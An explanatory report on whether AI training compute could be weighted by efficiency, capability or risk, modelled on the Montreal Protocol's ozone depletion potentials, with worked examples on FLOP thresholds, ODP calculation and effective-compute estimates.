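# Weighting AI compute by efficiency, capability or risk, on the model of ozone depletion potentials

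## Why would anyone weight compute instead of counting it?

Compute is the arithmetic that computers carry out to build and run an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The most capable models take very large amounts of it. Several laws, and most proposals for an international agreement on AI, therefore single out models by the compute that went into them. They count each arithmetic step as one unit, whatever its method or purpose.

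Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, states multiply the tonnage of each chemical by its ozone depletion potential, a measure of its potency, and add up the results. This lets one limit cover substances of very different strength. An AI agreement could in principle multiply each amount of compute by a weight before comparing it with a limit. The case for doing so depends on how well a raw count of compute works.

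### How to count training compute

Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic step. FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed.

A model uses compute at several stages. In pre-training, the developer trains it on a very large and varied body of data, which gives it general knowledge. In post-training, the developer improves the model with smaller and more specific data, with human feedback on its answers, or by teaching it to use tools. In inference, the finished model runs each time a user sends a request. A single request uses very little compute compared with training, but all the requests to a widely used system can together use several orders of magnitude more than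 training did.

Training compute is the total FLOP that goes into training a model. One way to estimate it is from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilisation, meaning the share of peak speed that the chips reach. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, with a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, performs 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week at full utilisation. A developer's report, *Thomson* (2026), applies the formula to real training under the EU's hardware-based method. One stage used 16 chips for 10,674 seconds at a peak of 2.25×10^15 FLOP/s and 30% utilisation, for a total of 1.15×10^20 FLOP. The largest model's total was about 4.6×10^23 FLOP, based on utilisation figures from the training of a smaller model. A flat 30% would have made that total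 less than half as large.

So even a raw count involves some judgement. There is also no agreed rule on which stages to include. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, whereas EU law counts all compute meant to enhance the model before release, including fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. Heim and Koessler argued for leaving out post-training, partly because it usually came to around 1% of pre-training compute at the time. That reason weakens as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning. The count also depends on which kinds of operation are included. One early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Read literally, this excludes the 16-bit operations behind the A100 figure above.

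### Why compute is the usual thing to limit

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for governing AI through compute. Compute is detectable because large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws heavily on the power grid. It is excludable because a supplier can refuse to sell a chip, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. It is also quantifiable, and its supply chain is very concentrated. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory used with them.

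A further advantage of counting FLOP is that a developer can estimate it before training starts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt work on AI far beyond human ability, has drafted an international agreement for that purpose. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the agreement would ideally limit capability itself, but uses FLOP because nobody can know what a model can do until after its training, when it may be too late to contain it. A weight that depends on tests of the finished model would likewise come too late for a rule meant to stop the training run.

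These properties hold best at large scale. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellite images reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, though they concede that the figure rests on a single open-source analysis. A facility with 100 such chips fits in a 12-metre container. In practice, the count also depends mostly on trust. Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report about themselves, and that none has built an independent technical way to verify them.

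### What existing thresholds do

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of threshold rules, lists this presumption as in force and shows no obligation attached to inference.

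The best-known American threshold is higher, at 10^26 operations. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers of models above that threshold to notify the government and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the threshold is still in use. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, says 10^26 FLOP has emerged as a standard for additional scrutiny, and California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, uses it to define a frontier model.

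Thresholds of this kind work as filters. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute to identify the models that deserve a closer look, and other evidence to determine what their developers must do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advises policymakers to prepare to replace the metric as well as the threshold value.

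A poor unit would do more damage in a treaty limit than in a filter that leads only to further tests, because crossing the limit might make a run illegal. If the limit applied to a country's yearly total, as limits under the Montreal Protocol do, the parties would also have to add together compute from quite different runs.

### Equal compute, unequal models

Raw FLOP is an incomplete measure because equal amounts of it can yield models of very different capability. MIRI acknowledges that a training run with good data and algorithms often produces a better model than a larger run with bad ones. Its examples of near-frontier models are DeepSeek-R1, at about 4×10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5×10^24. On those estimates, neither used more than half of the EU's 10^25 threshold. Post-training widens the differences in capability, and Heim and Koessler cite estimates that it can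 add as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Heavy use of inference may also widen them. *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 training FLOP in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons at length, though this is an illustration, not a measurement.

The relation between compute and capability also changes from year to year. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use the common estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. At the top of that range, the 10,000 chips would fall to about three over the same two years.

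A regulator can respond to this drift without weights by lowering the limit. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when algorithmic improvements or better hardware make that necessary. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes a raw FLOP ceiling that a panel of experts would revise regularly, using tests of model capability as a guide. This would be enough if all developers had equally good methods, because multiplying everyone's compute by five has the same effect as dividing the limit by five. Weights add something only when some developers have better methods than others at the same time, so that no single raw limit suits them all.

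Three invented training runs show the difference.

| Invented run | Model and method | Training compute | Above 10^25 FLOP? | Above 10^26 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | General model, reference method | 4×10^25 FLOP | Yes | No |
| B | General model, method five times as efficient | 10^25 FLOP | No, exactly on the line | No |
| C | Model trained on biological sequences | 2×10^23 FLOP | No | No |

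A used the most raw compute, four times as much as B and 200 times as much as C. Only A triggers the EU presumption, which requires more than 10^25 FLOP. Yet a developer using the reference method would need 5×10^25 FLOP to match B, which is more than A used.

Suppose regulators want to catch every general model at least as capable as A. The right limit is 4×10^25 FLOP for the reference method and 8×10^24 FLOP for B's method, assuming the fivefold advantage holds at that size. A raw limit at the higher figure would miss B, while one at the lower figure would catch reference-method runs with only a fifth of A's compute. The raw count also contains no information about C's field, so a regulator worried about biology would learn nothing from C's low position.

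There are four main candidates for a weight:

- An efficiency weight multiplies training compute by the number of times more compute a reference method would need to reach the same result.
- A capability weight follows from the model's scores on a set of tests.
- A risk weight reflects an assessment of the model's hazards, its safeguards or both.
- A domain weight depends on the field for which the developer trains the model, so that an operation spent on biology might count for more than one spent on translation.

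### Who has proposed weighting, and who has invoked Montreal

The idea of adjusting compute before regulating it developed mostly separately from the ozone treaty. In 2024, Heim and Koessler considered effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the method. They called it highly promising but advised against regulatory use for the time being, because researchers had not agreed on how to measure performance and outsiders lacked the access to check it. Their advice concerned domestic regulators, who can at least compel a company to hand over information, which a foreign government would find harder to do.

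Later proposals add risk, borrowing from finance. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, multiplies a model's effective training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for its autonomy and one for its reach into other systems. The result, "Effective Compute-at-Risk", is based on the risk-weighted assets in the Basel III rules for banks. It would determine how much testing and isolation is required for a system that a laboratory uses internally, at first under a voluntary national pilot. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, suggests tradable compute permits with a risk multiplier, drawing on carbon markets and bank capital rules. Trading does not require weights, however, and *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) would cap and trade unweighted FLOP, only for inference.

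Those who invoke the Montreal Protocol for AI have mostly drawn lessons about cooperation. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal to place the most advanced AI research in one international body, cites the world's move away from ozone-depleting CFCs as a precedent for its moratorium on such work elsewhere. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Protocol's success to scientific consensus on the danger, available substitutes, and financial arrangements that made cooperation attractive to developing countries. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, uses it to argue that an AI treaty is not unthinkable, but adds that far more money is at stake, comparing a CFC market of around $10 billion with the $4 trillion value of Nvidia's shares. The size of a market and the value of a company are different measures, but the gap is wide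 enough that his point probably holds. None of these three arguments relies on the Protocol's unit of account.

No published draft of an AI agreement appears to contain a table of weights. The drafts limit raw FLOP, raw speed, or numbers of chips normalised to a reference chip such as the H100. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for agreements and their verification, and four of the proposals specify thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), the full text of MIRI's draft, would make training above 10^24 FLOP illegal. The plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues sets this ceiling at 10^25, and the other two set it at 10^27. Under MIRI's draft, runs A and B would be illegal, and C would need advance approval and monitoring. A ceiling of 10^27 would permit all three, though A would need a licence.

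Two provisions in MIRI's draft nonetheless act partly like weights. It sets a separate, lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, where a little compute can add a lot of capability. It also invites exemptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. *Article IV* of If Anyone Builds It's related draft treaty requires a two-thirds vote of the executive council for an exemption. An exemption amounts to a domain weight of zero, so negotiators who adopted either text would already be deciding, field by field, that some compute counts for less.

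## How did ozone depletion potentials turn many chemicals into one unit?

Ozone in the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, are stable enough to reach the stratosphere intact. Ultraviolet light then breaks them apart, releasing chlorine. The chlorine acts as a catalyst, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Bromine from halons, a family of fire-fighting chemicals, destroys ozone in a similar way and does more damage per atom.

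A tonne of one chemical can therefore do far more damage than a tonne of another. Atmospheric scientists were comparing such gases by "efficiency factors" in the 1970s. Donald Wuebbles of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory introduced the ozone depletion potential (ODP) in 1981, and in 1987 it became the basis for the weights in the Montreal Protocol.

### What the number measures

Writing in 1989, Fisher, Hales and colleagues, in *Relative Effects on Stratospheric Ozone of Halogenated Methanes and Ethanes*, gave the usual definition:

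ODP of X = ozone loss per unit mass of X emitted ÷ ozone loss per unit mass of CFC-11 emitted

CFC-11 is the reference gas, so its ODP is 1. A gas with an ODP of 0.1 destroys a tenth as much ozone per tonne as CFC-11.

Gases last for very different times in the atmosphere, so the ratio depends on when the ozone loss is measured. The definition uses the steady state, which a computer model reaches by adding the gas at a constant rate until the ozone level stops changing. This is close to counting all the damage that a tonne ever does. To check, Fisher and colleagues modelled a single release of 5 million tonnes of a gas and added up the ozone loss over the following decades. HCFC-22, a refrigerant from the hydrochlorofluorocarbon family, which replaced many CFCs, caused 0.047 times as much loss as CFC-11, close to its steady-state ODP of 0.042 in the same model.

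The ODP calculations set each emission rate at a level that destroyed about 1% of the model's ozone. This loss was large enough to distinguish from numerical noise but small enough to stay roughly proportional to the emissions.

Four groups ran their own models, and their ODPs for HCFC-22 ranged from 0.032 to 0.071. The lowest figure came from Du Pont, then a large manufacturer of CFCs, and the highest from a research company, Atmospheric and Environmental Research. The models disagreed largely about hydroxyl, a reactive molecule in the lower atmosphere that breaks HCFCs down before they can reach the ozone layer. Hydroxyl also removes methyl chloroform, a solvent whose lifetime scientists had estimated from measurements of the open air that did not depend on any one group's model. When Fisher and colleagues scaled every model to that lifetime, the range narrowed to between 0.043 and 0.057.

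### The formula, term by term

Researchers can also estimate an ODP without a full model run. Burkholder, Hodnebrog and colleagues, in *Summary of Abundances, Lifetimes, ODPs, REs, GWPs, and GTPs*, an annex to the 2022 Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion, give this formula for a gas that contains chlorine:

ODP = (n ÷ 3) × (f ÷ f₁₁) × (τ ÷ τ₁₁) × (m₁₁ ÷ m)

The subscript 11 marks the values for CFC-11. The terms are as follows:

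- n is the number of chlorine atoms in a molecule. CFC-11 has three, hence the division by 3.
- f is the fractional release factor, the share of the gas that has broken down in the stratosphere and given up its chlorine.
- τ is the total lifetime. A gas that lasts longer builds up to a higher concentration for the same yearly emissions.
- m is the mass of a molecule. This ratio is upside down because a tonne of a lighter gas contains more molecules.

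The method is "semi-empirical" because f comes from observation. *Ozone Depletion and Chlorine Loading Potentials*, by Pyle, Wuebbles and colleagues, described it in the early 1990s, when models still could not reproduce the large ozone losses in the lower stratosphere. Aircraft had sampled the Arctic stratosphere in early 1989. Researchers could work out how much of a gas had broken down by comparing its concentration there with its concentration in air entering the stratosphere. For HCFC-22, this gave an ODP about 20% to 80% above the range from the models.

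The current inputs for HCFC-22 come from Burkholder and colleagues and from a companion chapter, *Scenarios and Information for Policymakers*, by Daniel, Reimann and colleagues.

| Term | HCFC-22 | CFC-11 | Ratio in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine atoms | 1 | 3 | 0.333 |
| Fractional release | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.319 |
| Lifetime in years | 11.6 | 52 | 0.223 |
| Molecular mass | 86.5 | 137.4 | 1.59 (inverted) |
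| Product (the ODP) | | | 0.038 |

The product matches the 0.038 that Burkholder and colleagues list, and Daniel and colleagues give 0.037. Both are below the treaty's figure of 0.055. HCFC-22's short lifetime lowers the result most, since hydroxyl destroys most of the gas near the ground. Without the release term, the result would be 0.118, which is the chlorine loading potential, a measure of how much chlorine enters the stratosphere. It overstates the damage from HCFC-22 because the gas breaks down more slowly than CFC-11 in the stratosphere.

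Burkholder and colleagues give bromine an enhancement factor of 60, so one bromine atom counts as 60 chlorine atoms. Halon-1301 has one bromine atom, no chlorine, a lifetime of 72 years and a fractional release of 0.32. Together these give it an ODP of about 17, roughly 450 times that of HCFC-22.

### From tonnes to ODP-tonnes

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 3*, the treaty provision on calculating control levels, turns these potencies into an accounting rule. The Secretariat is the office that administers the treaty under the United Nations Environment Programme. A state's calculated production is the sum, within each group of substances, of the yearly tonnage of each multiplied by its listed ODP. The same steps give calculated imports and exports. Then:

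consumption = production + imports − exports

The treaty lists ODPs in its annexes. In the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex A*, CFC-12 has a weight of 1.0 and CFC-113 a weight of 0.8, and both belong to Group I. Suppose a state produces 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and 500 tonnes of CFC-113 in a year. Its production is (1,000 × 1.0) + (500 × 0.8) = 1,400 ODP-tonnes. If it also imports 100 tonnes of CFC-12 and exports 250 tonnes of CFC-113, its consumption is 1,400 + (100 × 1.0) − (250 × 0.8) = 1,300 ODP-tonnes.

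"Consumption" here is calculated from production, imports and exports, so there is no need to track each refrigerator or can of foam. Since 1993, a state has not been allowed to subtract exports to countries outside the treaty. If the 250 tonnes in the example went to such a country, the exporter's consumption would be 1,500 ODP-tonnes. Each group of chemicals is totalled separately, so this figure excludes halons, which are in Group II.

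Article 3 assigns the calculation to each state, but in practice the UNEP Ozone Secretariat does it. Under the Secretariat's reporting instructions, governments submit figures in metric tonnes without multiplying them by ODPs. *Factsheet 16 4 2 ODP values* (2016), a guide from the UN's OzonAction programme, explains that the Secretariat then converts the figures and calculates each state's official production and consumption. Developing countries send another yearly report to the Multilateral Fund, which helps pay for their phase-out, and the Fund's secretariat converts those figures.

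This division of labour prevents a government from lowering its total by choosing favourable weights, since all totals use the same table. The raw tonnages remain on file, so anyone with access to them can recalculate past totals with different weights. The Secretariat also deducts exempt uses, but it relies on each government to specify how much of its production and trade is exempt.

Weighting can noticeably change a trend. Chemical plants use some ozone-depleting substances as feedstock, the raw material for other products, and the treaty exempts this use from its limits. Daniel and colleagues report that the mass of such feedstock grew by 75% between 2009 and 2019. Weighted by ODP, it grew by only 41%, because most of the growth was in HCFC-22, one of the weaker ozone depleters. With the treaty's older weights, the increase would be 46%. Whether the tonnes were weighted therefore mattered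 much more here than which of the two sets of ODPs was used.

### Four conditions behind the unit

An ODP-tonne is meaningful because ozone depletion approximately meets each of four conditions: the substances share a causal pathway, their combined harm is close to the sum of their separate harms, each substance has the same weight whoever uses it, and that weight changes slowly.

Substances share a pathway when they do the same kind of damage by the same basic route. CFCs, HCFCs and halons all deplete ozone by carrying chlorine or bromine into the stratosphere. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain neither element, so their ODP is zero, but many are strong greenhouse gases. When the parties decided to limit HFCs, they adopted a different weight, the global warming potential, which compares a gas's warming effect with that of carbon dioxide. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex C* gives HCFC-22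 an ODP of 0.055 and a 100-year global warming potential of 1,810. Each weight is valid for only one harm, and the treaty does not combine them.

Nitrous oxide, which the Protocol does not control, shows how far the pathway to ozone loss can vary. It destroys ozone through nitrogen oxides rather than chlorine or bromine, yet Burkholder and colleagues still assign it an ODP of 0.017. The comparison works because atmospheric models can calculate the ozone loss from both kinds of chemistry. The unit depends on a common result that scientists can measure and predict.

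When harm is nearly additive, a second tonne does about as much damage as the first, so a total of many small sources is informative. For regions where chlorine destroys ozone quickly, Pyle and colleagues treat the loss as proportional to the chlorine released. Bromine is less additive because its reactions involve chlorine and its strength depends on how much chlorine is present. The weight of a halon, which contains bromine, therefore depends slightly on what others have emitted. Models in the early 1990s estimated that a bromine atom was 10 to 80 times as effective at destroying ozone as a chlorine atom, depending on the model and the gas.

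Adding ODP-tonnes also hides differences in when the harm occurs. Fisher and colleagues compared two gases emitted at constant rates, one with a lifetime of 5 years and the other of 100. The ratio of their concentrations took about 400 years to settle, and until then the short-lived gas did relatively more harm than its ODP implied. Pyle and colleagues warned that HCFCs and many halons could have two to five times their steady-state effect over some shorter periods. For the 2022 assessment, Daniel and colleagues stopped comparing future scenarios by total ODP-weighted emissions and instead calculated chlorine levels and ozone loss over time. The treaty can still use the simpler sum, because setting yearly limits requires ranking substances by potency but doesn't require forecasting the ozone layer in a given decade.

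A single weight also works only if the damage depends on the substance and not on who emits it, where or why. CFC-11 meets this condition because it lasts about 52 years and winds spread it around the world, so a tonne does the same damage whichever country it comes from. The effect of very short-lived substances, which last less than about six months, depends on where and when they enter the air, because a release close to strong upward currents is more likely to reach the stratosphere. Burkholder and colleagues caution that their single values for these gases are representative and will not fit every place and season.

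Even the meaning of ODP becomes uncertain for very short-lived substances. *The Ozone Depletion Potential Definition and Very Short-Lived Substances (CF3I and HCFOs)*, an industry page on research by Jun Zhang, Wuebbles and others, describes a separate "stratospheric ODP" that leaves out ozone lost in the lower atmosphere. For one substitute chemical, HCFO-1233zd(E), that loss was about 53% of the total. The two versions of ODP would therefore differ by roughly a factor of two for this gas, although its effect is tiny by either measure.

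Other short-lived gases matter more, such as dichloromethane, a solvent that the Protocol does not control. Daniel and colleagues project that continued emissions at the present rate would lower total ozone by an average of 0.8 to 1.7 Dobson units (the standard unit for total ozone) over 2020 to 2070. Ending all future emissions of the controlled substances would raise it by about 2 units over the same period. Emissions of the chemicals with the least stable weights can therefore be large enough to affect how much ozone is lost.

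The feedstock exemption is a second departure from the rule that use does not matter, this one caused by policy. A molecule of HCFC-22 has the same potency in a chemical plant as in a cooling system, but the treaty counts it as zero in the plant because the plant is supposed to transform it into something else. Some escapes anyway, and Daniel and colleagues estimate that leaks linked to feedstock came to between 15,000 and 19,000 ODP-tonnes in 2019.

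Finally, a weight must change slowly enough for industry and governments to plan around it. The ODPs in the 2022 assessment are almost identical to those of 2018, but they change more over longer periods. The best estimate for HCFC-22 fell by a third in about thirty years, from 0.055 in the early 1990s to 0.037, mostly because scientists corrected their estimates of how the gas behaves. A changing atmosphere could also alter the true value. In one model, Fisher and colleagues doubled the background levels of carbon dioxide, methane, carbon monoxide and bromine and raised nitrous oxide by a fifth. The ODP of HCFC-22 rose from 0.057 to 0.076, while that of CFC-12 hardly changed.

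### Raw compute against the same conditions

Ozone-depleting chemicals all damage the ozone layer, but training runs can cause different kinds of harm. Run C, the hypothetical biological model, might help somebody design a dangerous pathogen, while Run A, the large general model, might cause harm through cyberattacks, fraud or unintended actions. No accepted method converts FLOPs into a quantity of harm.

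Compute also doesn't add up the way tonnes of CFC-11 do. Ten separate runs of 4×10^24 FLOP use as much compute as run A, but the ten weaker models are unlikely to match what A can do. Concentrating compute in one run therefore matters, whereas chlorine does the same damage to the ozone layer whether it comes from one factory or ten. People can also run many copies of a finished model at little extra cost, so harm depends heavily on what happens after training. A limit on each run addresses this better than a limit on a country's yearly total.

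An arithmetic step is physically the same for every user, but run B's fivefold advantage comes from its developer's training method, so an efficiency weight would measure that method rather than the arithmetic. Any competent laboratory can measure how fast hydroxyl destroys HCFC-22, but a developer may be the only one that knows how it trained its model, and it has commercial reasons to keep that secret.

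A fixed weight for AI compute would also go out of date much faster than an ODP. Scher and Thiergart use the common estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a fixed weight would become as outdated in four to five months as the ODP of HCFC-22 did in three decades.

An ODP is a ratio, and Pyle and colleagues expected models to calculate the ratio between two gases more reliably than the absolute ozone loss from either, since the same errors affect both and partly cancel. A weight for AI could likewise be a ratio between two training runs, without any estimate of total harm. A ratio of harms would still require some account of how each run causes damage. A ratio of efficiencies would require only the amounts of compute that two methods need to reach the same test result, but it would rank runs by capability and not measure their danger.

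## What is effective compute, and how is it calculated?

Effective compute restates a training run as the compute that a chosen reference method would have needed for the same result. The reference method corresponds to CFC-11 in the ozone treaty, and the efficiency multiplier corresponds to the ODP:

E = m × C

C is the run's training compute in FLOP. The multiplier m is the FLOP that the reference method would need to reach the same result, divided by C. Multiplying m by C cancels C, so effective compute, E, is the FLOP that the reference method would need. Effective compute therefore measures how well a model performs, expressed in FLOP.

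Run A has an m of 1, so its effective compute is 4×10^25 FLOP. Run B has an m of 5, so its effective compute is 5×10^25 FLOP. B's total exceeds A's as long as B's m is above 4. Run C has no obvious m, because a model of biological sequences can't be evaluated on the same tests as a general model. It would need its own reference method, and its total could not then be added to those of A and B without a further conversion.

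Hernandez and Brown, at OpenAI, made an early estimate of growth in effective compute in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). The compute used in the largest AI experiments had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and they had measured a 25-fold gain in efficiency over the same period. They multiplied the two to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They called this more speculative than the rest of their work because the efficiency figure came from image classifiers, while the largest experiments included systems that played games or processed language.

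### Retraining models to a fixed result

The direct way to find m is to train models by different methods until they reach the same score, and compare the FLOP. Hernandez and Brown used the score of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. They trained newer designs from scratch, mostly with open-source code, and noted when each one matched that score. They calculated the compute by multiplying the FLOP per image by the number of images in one pass through the data and the number of passes.

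EfficientNet-b0, a design from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half as many FLOP per pass, so its m was 44. This means efficiency doubled every 16 months. The doubling time was similar, at 17 months, when the target was the higher accuracy of a later model, ResNet-50. The task affected the rate much more than the target score did. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown calculated a 61-fold gain in three years.

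Small choices in the experiment also affected m. The original AlexNet training took 90 passes, but the model had reached 78.8% after 62. If its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a gain of 30 instead of 44. The same proportional error would reduce run B's multiplier from 5 to 3.4 and put A back ahead of B. Hernandez and Brown also found that lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) smoothly instead of in steps often made the newer designs look two to four times more efficient, with no meaningful change in final accuracy.

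Training a new design to an old score takes little compute. But a regulator checking a frontier model would want to know how much compute the old method needs to reach the new score. For run B, finding out would take a run of 5×10^25 FLOP, larger than A or B itself. Testing both methods on small models would avoid this large run, but it only works if m stays the same as the models grow. For some advances, m can't be measured because nobody would fund the run needed to measure it. Hernandez and Brown suggest that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, to the level of the Go program AlphaGo could have taken a thousand times more compute, or even more.

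### Fitting scaling laws to published models

The alternative is to estimate m statistically from models that others have already trained. Erdil and Besiroglu did this for image classifiers in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) and found that effective compute doubled about every 9 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.6 to 25.4 months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues then applied the approach to text in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024).

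They began with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better:

L = L₀ + a ÷ N^α + b ÷ D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the amount of training data. L₀ is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, and a, b, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues then assumed that better methods make each parameter and each piece of data count for more as time passes:

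N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t)

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t)

The variable t is the number of years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are growth rates. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute is 6 × N_eff × D_eff. Dividing one by the other gives the multiplier:

m = e^((g_N + g_D) × t)

To estimate the growth rates, they collected results for more than 400 language models on three standard sets of text. About 231 of the models had enough information to use. They compared around 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted the results of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version, which drops L₀ because they could not estimate it reliably from the data, gave a doubling time for effective compute of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3. Pooling the ten best versions gave 7.8 months and a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6.

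Those intervals are wide for a legal weight. A method two years newer than the reference has an m of about 7 if the doubling time is 8.4 months, but m ranges from about 3 to 40 across the 4.5-to-14.3-month interval. If run B had used such a method, its effective compute could be anywhere from 3×10^25 to 4×10^26 FLOP, a range that includes A's 4×10^25.

A second difficulty is that the formula for m uses only one fact about a particular run, its date. Two models published on the same day therefore get the same multiplier, however good or bad their developers' methods. Ho and colleagues warn that their approach cannot give reliable figures for specific innovations. They tried it on one, the transformer, which had become the dominant design in language models, and estimated that it was equivalent to a 7.2-fold increase in compute, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. The method is good at describing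 a whole field over several years, but it does not distinguish well between individual runs.

Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the field-wide trend implies a 22,000-fold gain, but no comparison in the data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, partly because early researchers never trained their models with enough compute for such a saving to appear. The fit also can't separate better algorithms from better data. This might not matter to a regulator, since either can produce a stronger model, but it means that m reflects the developer's training data as well as its algorithms.

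### Gains made after training

Both kinds of study leave out improvements made after the main training run. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, extended the idea to these with the compute-equivalent gain. Its calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the improvement.
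2. Measure its performance with the improvement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that would reach the second result without the improvement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

They ran no experiments and relied on published results, which usually allowed only a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outperformed GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20.

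| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as share of original | Cost of running the model, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on factual, maths and date questions | About 0.1% | Same |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Having a second model pick the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
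| InstructGPT (training on instructions and human preferences) | Over 3,900 on following instructions; none on many language tests | About 0.31% | Same |

The result depends heavily on the test. Minerva was a language model trained further on carefully cleaned scientific text. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from this training at 5 on a test of school mathematics and 1,700 on a harder one. When Minerva also answered each question many times and submitted the most common answer, the second estimate rose to 1.2 million. The researchers considered some of these figures implausible and attributed them to their assumption that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. An estimate can also be huge because the calculation divides by the effect of extra training compute, which may barely improve scores on a given test.

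Effective compute can change after a run has ended, which is a problem for a treaty. Suppose run A's developer applies an improvement that has a gain of 5 and requires an extra 1% of the original compute. The raw total rises from 4×10^25 to 4.04×10^25 FLOP, while the effective total rises to 2×10^26, four times B's. A customer who finds a better prompt could have a similar effect without any training. A treaty would have to specify when effective compute is counted and which improvements are allowed at that point. It could not simply list a gain for each technique, as the Montreal Protocol lists an ODP for each substance, and multiply the gains together. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the gains diminish as developers combine techniques for the same task, though they lacked the data to test this.

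### How laboratories have used the unit

AI companies adopted effective compute before any regulator did, to decide when to test their models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic promised in version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during training, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning. The increase could come from any combination of raw compute and efficiency, so doubling both would trigger a test.

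Anthropic designed the tests to give a warning when a model would still need about six times as much effective compute to reach the level Anthropic considered dangerous. Effective compute could grow only fourfold between tests, so a model that narrowly avoided the warning at one test would still be below that level at the next.

Google DeepMind chose a longer interval in version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), aiming to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023 set a shorter one, promising evaluations "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*).

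Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have taken without improvements in pre-training or fine-tuning, and planned to track it through measures such as loss on a test set. Google DeepMind called it a measure of performance that uses scaling laws to combine model size, data, algorithmic progress and compute. Google DeepMind also said that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times larger, which is consistent with increasing parameters and data by the same factor, since the square root of 6 is about 2.4. Neither document contains a formula for m or specifies a common reference model, so Anthropic's fourfold and Google DeepMind's sixfold increases may not be on the same scale.

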